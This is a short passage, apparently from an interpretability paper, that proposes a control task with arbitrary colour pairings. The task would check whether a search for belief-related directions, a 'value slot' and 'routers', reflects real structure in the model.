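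A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would give the search a stricter baseline. One could assign each colour an arbitrary partner, such as green for blue, and train directions so that copying them from a "blue" text makes the model answer "green". To prevent memorisation, the test would need colours whose partners followed from a rule but had not occurred in training. If the search also succeeded on this task, we could learn little about the model from its success on belief. There would be considerably stronger evidence that the value slot and the routers belong to the model if the search found them but failed on the control task.
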